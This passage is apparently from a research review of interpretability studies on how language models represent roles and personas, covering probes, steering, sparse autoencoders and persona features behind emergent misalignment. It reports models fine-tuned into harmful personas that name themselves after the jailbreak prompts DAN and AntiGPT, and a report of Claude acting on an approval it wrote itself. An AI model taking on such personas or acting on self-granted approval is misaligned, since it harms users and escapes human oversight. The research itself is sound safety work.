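None of these studies measured $r$. A researcher could measure it on the OLMo checkpoints and the public adapters, since their effect on the user's coin is already known. The researcher would give each model several thousand ordinary requests, remove the rules that stop generation at the end of a turn, and count how often the model goes on to write a user's message without being given a user tag. If the count rose at the DPO stage or with the bad-advice adapters, the shift in predictions and the speaker errors might share a cause.

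## Measurements of roles inside the network

When a model answers as a customer, its activations might show whether it has lost track of its role or only taken on a new persona. Its text alone doesn't show this. Researchers have looked for where models represent roles and how narrow fine-tuning changes those representations. Most were studying harmful behaviour or simulated users, so their results are only indirect evidence about role errors.

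### Three instruments

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a network had only two per text, and a researcher placed the same two texts under different role tags.

| Text | Under the user's tag | Under the assistant's tag |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is late | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| The refund is due | (0, 4) | (2, 4) |

The first number follows the tag, and the second follows how much the text concerns money.

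A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. It converts a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a probability. Here the probe $p = \sigma(4h_1 - 4)$, where $h_1$ is the first number and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, gives a 98 percent probability of the assistant's role for the right-hand column and 2 percent for the other. A probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it.

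Subtracting the average activation under the user's tag, (0, 2.5), from the average under the assistant's tag, (2, 2.5), gives the direction (2, 0). The topic cancels out because both averages cover the same texts. In steering, researchers add such a direction to the activations while the model is writing. Adding (2, 0) to the activation for the refund text under the user's tag gives (2, 4), the same activation as under the assistant's tag.

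A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $a_i$ is how active it is. At any one token, $a_i$ is zero for nearly all features. In the example, (2, 4) might be two units of an "assistant's turn" feature plus four of a "money" feature. Training the autoencoder produces the features, and researchers then name them by looking at the texts that activate them most, so a feature's name is an interpretation.

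### Tags and writing style

In real conversations, writing style correlates with role tags, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn to recognise style alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* avoided this by placing identical passages of web text under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, so the probe could distinguish roles only by their tags.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening, including the model's reasoning. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning tokens an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning, compared with 3 percent for the user's tokens and 5 percent for the assistant's answers. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning tokens still averaged 83 percent. Untagged text that sounds like reasoning evidently puts the network in much the same state as text tagged as reasoning.

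Inferring roles from style is not an error in itself when the tags are gone, because style is the best evidence left. But it fits the finding that fine-tuned models learn shortcuts in place of the tags. It also suggests why a speaker error might continue once it starts. The network may represent a sentence in a customer's style as user text, even when it appears in the assistant's turn. These measurements come from one conversation, although the paper reports similar results for the other roles.

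### A mark on the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed neutral descriptions in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the activations. The model had not necessarily written the text, so the experiment measured how it treats whatever stands under its own tag. If $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions of a text, and the other distances have matching names, then

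$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

If the user and system versions are 1 apart and the assistant version is 4 from each, $R_A$ is 0.25. If all three are equally far apart, $R_A$ is 1. Li and colleagues say that a model has a self-index if, at some layer beyond the first third of the network, the assistant version stands apart from the other two in at least 80 percent of the test texts.

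Li and colleagues found a self-index in 13 of 25 open-weight models. They also asked each model who had written the message. Seven models recognised messages under their own tag as their own, and all seven had a self-index. If recognition were unrelated to having a self-index, there would be only a 0.4 percent chance of all seven having one. The other 18 models did not recognise such messages, which fits the bias towards crediting the user that Ranjan and colleagues found.

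To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models. In each layer, they replaced the activation's values along eight directions with the values from the same text in a user's message. The models then claimed the message as their own at most 7 percent of the time. The reverse edit made them claim users' messages, though in the weakest case it closed only 9 percent of the gap. The models still correctly answered at least 93 percent of unrelated questions, such as what the last number in the message was, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

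The same edits changed what some models did. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. A model should wait for a guess if the message is in its own turn, and make a guess if the message is in the user's turn. In every version of the game that the unedited model could play, at least one edit moved the model's choice in the predicted direction, and none moved it the other way. This resembles the reports in which Claude misjudged the source of an approval it had written itself and wrongly acted on it. However, the edited models still spoke as the assistant and only played the wrong part in the game.

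The mark can depend on small details of the template. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block in earlier assistant messages. With the block in place, the model's own message was distinct at all 64 layers. Without it, and with reasoning switched off, the message was distinct at only nine layers, and the probability that the model claimed it fell from 79 to 10 percent. In a similar test on the two gpt-oss models, the mark weakened but did not disappear. Leaving such a block out of the training transcripts could therefore remove one of the model's main cues to what it wrote earlier, although nobody has tested this.

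Training must also matter, because Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning in agent programs creates the self-index. They did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether narrow fine-tuning can weaken it.

### The user as a direction

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction that represents the user. They had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The user role vector is the average difference between the activations at the first token of the two reflections:

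$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d, \text{user}) - h(d, \text{assistant})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of conversations and $h$ the activation at one layer.

They then asked the model to write a request to an assistant and rated how user-like it was from 1 to 5, based on its brevity, informality and gradual release of information. The average score was 1.51 without steering, 3.76 with steering towards the user and 1.05 with steering towards the assistant. When the request was for help with flat-pack furniture, steering towards the user produced a short, plain request, while steering towards the assistant produced a long paragraph about checking the inventory and tightening the fasteners.

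Strong steering made the model exaggerate user behaviour. When it played a confused maths student, it expressed doubt in 57.2 percent of its messages, compared with 39.4 percent without steering and 33.7 percent for real students. It also made mistakes at more than twice the rate of real students.

The vector probably represents a typical user's persona more than the user's turn in the conversation. Because chat models default to the assistant's role, Jeong and colleagues built the vector from reflections that the model wrote in answer to an instruction. An assistant's casual reply might therefore score high on the vector even when it contains no role error.

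In 3,150 simulated conversations without steering, the vector's activation correlated with how closely the simulated user resembled a real one (0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length). In a separate set of long conversations, the activation declined over successive turns. This fits the tendency of models playing users to drift back into the assistant role, but it is little evidence about assistants drifting into the user role.

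### The assistant and its characters

The assistant axis is another difference of averages. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had three models play up to 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's ordinary answers. This direction closely matches the main way the characters differ from one another, with consultants and reviewers at the assistant's end and ghosts and bards at the other.

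Steering a model away from the assistant's end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen3-32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model from Alibaba, but with steering it said that it was born in São Paulo. PlurPO's model similarly invented a human past when it spoke as the user's sister, although its users had not assigned it a character.

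Position on the axis does not identify the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many characters, the position in one turn correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next (0.39 to 0.52). The content of the user's latest message predicted the position well, and emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved the model furthest from the assistant. The change in position from the previous answer was much harder to predict, so the model may be responding mainly to each new message.

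Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to study which features characters share with the assistant. They compared the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model when it answered normally, played one of four personas, and wrote stories. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and for every persona, including a dog. In stories, nearly all the features tied to the assistant's traits and identity were active in 2.2 percent of samples or fewer. A persona in the model's own turn therefore seems to be added to the assistant, whereas characters in stories lack these shared features.

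Danilov and colleagues also found two features that separate detached answers from what they call immersive simulation mode, in which the model writes from inside a character or scene. The table shows how often each feature was active.

| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% |
| English teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Factory robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
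| Dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuation of a story | 20.5% | 100% |

Suppressing these features made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a role. The teacher, whose manner is closest to the assistant's, activated feature 133 least.

The ordinary assistant sometimes entered this mode without being asked to. Feature 133 was active in 23 percent of its answers when the user expressed stress and 16.2 percent when the user expressed anger. Some of those answers contained theatrical language and stage directions. PlurPO's prompts were often emotional too, so a similar mode might have helped the sister's voice appear, but nobody has looked for these features in that model. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but they used only four personas and based the features' names on a language model's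 descriptions of steering's effects.

### What narrow training raises and lowers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates what changes in emergent misalignment by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, from a dictionary of 2.1 million, and steered the original model with each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the next strongest features concern sarcasm or fiction, and one concerns first-person narrative.

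OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation fell after fine-tuning. The feature that fell most, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, is also the most active of all features at the end of the marker that opens an assistant's message. Restoring its activation reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent.

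Although this feature is very active at the assistant's tag, its fall more likely reflects the loss of a style of answering than the loss of a role. The web pages that activate it most contain practical explanations, and suppressing it makes answers whimsical and abstract. When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, the feature ranked ninth among those more active in the assistant's answers. The eight features above it separate the two speakers more sharply and would be better for tracking speaker errors, but OpenAI does not report whether training changed them.

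The pattern also appears in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of them on harmful advice and on good advice about the same subjects. Compared with good advice, harmful advice raised features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and lowered those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. The table shows the effect of restoring one lowered feature in models trained on bad medical advice.

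| Model | Restored feature | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claims to the assistant's role | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

A feature for claiming the assistant's role worked about as well as a feature for politeness, so the treatment's effect is not evidence that the models had lost their role. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from the original training to the assistant's role, which would leave the role intact.

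Most of the features that shifted furthest had no clear relation to harm. They concerned things such as the assistant's turns, the structure of the conversation and the form of the prompt. Vetter and colleagues were looking for causes of misalignment, so they steered mainly with features that sounded relevant to it. The features they left aside may be the most interesting part of their data for role errors, and someone studying speaker and format errors would start with them.

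The change is easier to read in reasoning models. OpenAI trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The original model sometimes recalled in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the trained model occasionally "misremembers" its role and describes itself as something else, such as a "bad boy persona". It also used the names AntiGPT and DAN, which come from or echo well-known prompts for getting around a model's rules. Wang and colleagues found such names on substantially more prompts after training that rewarded bad advice than after training that rewarded good advice. The model misremembers its character but still reasons about how to answer the user, so this is a change of persona and not a speaker error.

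### Persona corruption and role miscasting

A model can become harmful because all its characters get worse or because it chooses a bad character more often. Researchers who compared models' persona geometry in 2026 call these persona corruption and role miscasting. Their "role" is a character, or persona, and not a participant in the conversation. If behaviour depends on the context only through the choice of character, then

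$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{harm} \mid r)$$

where $x$ is the context and $r$ a character. Corruption raises the second factor, and miscasting changes the first.

Suppose a model plays a helpful character 95 percent of the time and a villain 5 percent of the time. The helpful character gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and the villain 60 percent, so about 4 percent of all answers are harmful. If corruption raises both characters' rates by 18 percentage points, the total rises to 22 percent. If miscasting instead raises the villain's share to 35 percent and changes nothing else, the total is also about 22 percent, so we can't distinguish corruption from miscasting by the overall harm rate alone.

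The researchers averaged activations for 48 to 200 characters per model family, before and after narrow fine-tuning. They treated a shift shared by all characters as a sign of corruption, and an additional shift in the assistant as a sign of miscasting. One shared shift explained most of the change, but it also appeared in a control model that had stayed harmless and coherent after its fine-tuning, so it may be a general effect of narrow training.

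The assistant's extra movement correlated more closely with harm. Within each family, models whose assistant had moved further from the other characters gave more misaligned answers. Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only Qwen had enough for a significance test. In a wider search over many geometric measures, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

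In another control model, a mismatch in the prompt format had caused incoherence but not misalignment. The researchers found that this model's default state, with no character assigned, was far from its state when told to play an assistant. A format problem alone might thus separate a model's default from the assistant it is meant to be. That would fit the view that missing or altered markers cause role errors, but this is a single model, and averages over incoherent text are hard to interpret. The researchers did not report whether the model spoke as the wrong participant.

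They doubt that their measurements can separate corruption from miscasting, because they have to tell the model to play a character in order to measure it, and that instruction changes the context. Fine-tuning may also make every character more sensitive to context, which the formula does not allow for. The characters' average harm rate did not significantly follow the model's general harm rate, which counts against simple corruption, but this result has the same weakness.

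Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a third possibility, that the model gets worse at keeping its characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale in 73 percent of its answers, up from 19 percent. Training on secure code also raised the share to 48 percent, so fine-tuning of any kind accounted for much of the change.

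They also measured how many directions the characters' activations vary along, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Equal variance along two directions gives 2, while a split of 9 to 1 gives about 1.2. In Qwen3-235B, the ratio was lower after training on insecure code than in the original or the secure-code control. The study of corruption and miscasting found the opposite, with a higher ratio in every fine-tuned model, harmless controls included. The two measured different things, since Costa and Vicente read the last token of a prompt that names a character and the other researchers averaged over whole answers. Neither result can yet serve as a general sign of damaged personas.

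The training method can also affect how far misalignment spreads. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models trained with LoRA adapters, misalignment spread from both insecure code and bad medical advice. When all the weights were trained, it spread from the medical advice, at about 22 percent, but hardly at all from the code. In the comparison of persona geometry, the only model with all its weights trained was a Gemma model, so its larger shift could be due to the model family or the training method.

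### What steering adds

Steering can rule out features that change during training but don't affect the model's behaviour. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect, and only a fifth of the features selected as relevant caused misalignment when steered. Random features from the same pool almost never did. Their best misalignment rates averaged 0.06 to 0.20 percent, compared with 2.22 to 4.63 percent for the selected features. Correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature causes a behaviour.

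A successful intervention still may not show how training produced the behaviour. Intervening on several of the features that were best at causing misalignment failed to remove it from fine-tuned models. Restoring a helpful feature is also ambiguous, because a strong push towards helpfulness could hide a fault elsewhere. Wang and colleagues came closer to the cause by showing that activating the toxic persona feature in the original model lowers its loss on bad advice and raises it on nearly all good advice. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours strengthening that feature.

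The type of edit matters too. Adding a large vector can push activations outside their normal range, as the overly confused maths student suggests. Li and colleagues instead inserted values that the network had computed for the same text in another role, and checked that unrelated answers stayed correct. Their edits are therefore the most convincing causal evidence about roles in the narrow sense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its directions before any misaligned model exists, so they can't merely describe the effects of the fine-tuning, and compares them with matched random directions.

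### Internal readings and wrong-role speech

None of these studies relates an internal measurement to how often a fine-tuned model speaks as the wrong participant. Li and colleagues' edits make a model attribute a message to the wrong participant. Jeong and colleagues relate their vector to user-like writing, but only when the model is supposed to play the user. Steering along the assistant axis makes models speak as people, but in conversations that assign them a character. The work on emergent misalignment counts harmful answers. In the coin-flip result, the words a model predicts for the user follow the assistant's preferences, but the researcher opened the user's turn.

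PlurPO's model from before the corrective round would suit a first test, because it often answered statements of harmful conduct as a character. A researcher could sample several answers to the same statement and compare those in the assistant's voice with those in a character's. The statement should stay the same because emotional messages by themselves shift activations along the assistant axis. The researcher should measure activations at the token just before the answer begins, because later activations, in an answer that opens with "I cancelled my shift" for example, would reflect the words already written.

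If the readings differed there, the next step would be to shift the activations back towards the assistant and count again how many answers the model gives as the sister, using shifts of equal strength in random directions for comparison. Blank and incoherent replies would also have to be counted, since they too would reduce the number of answers given as the sister.
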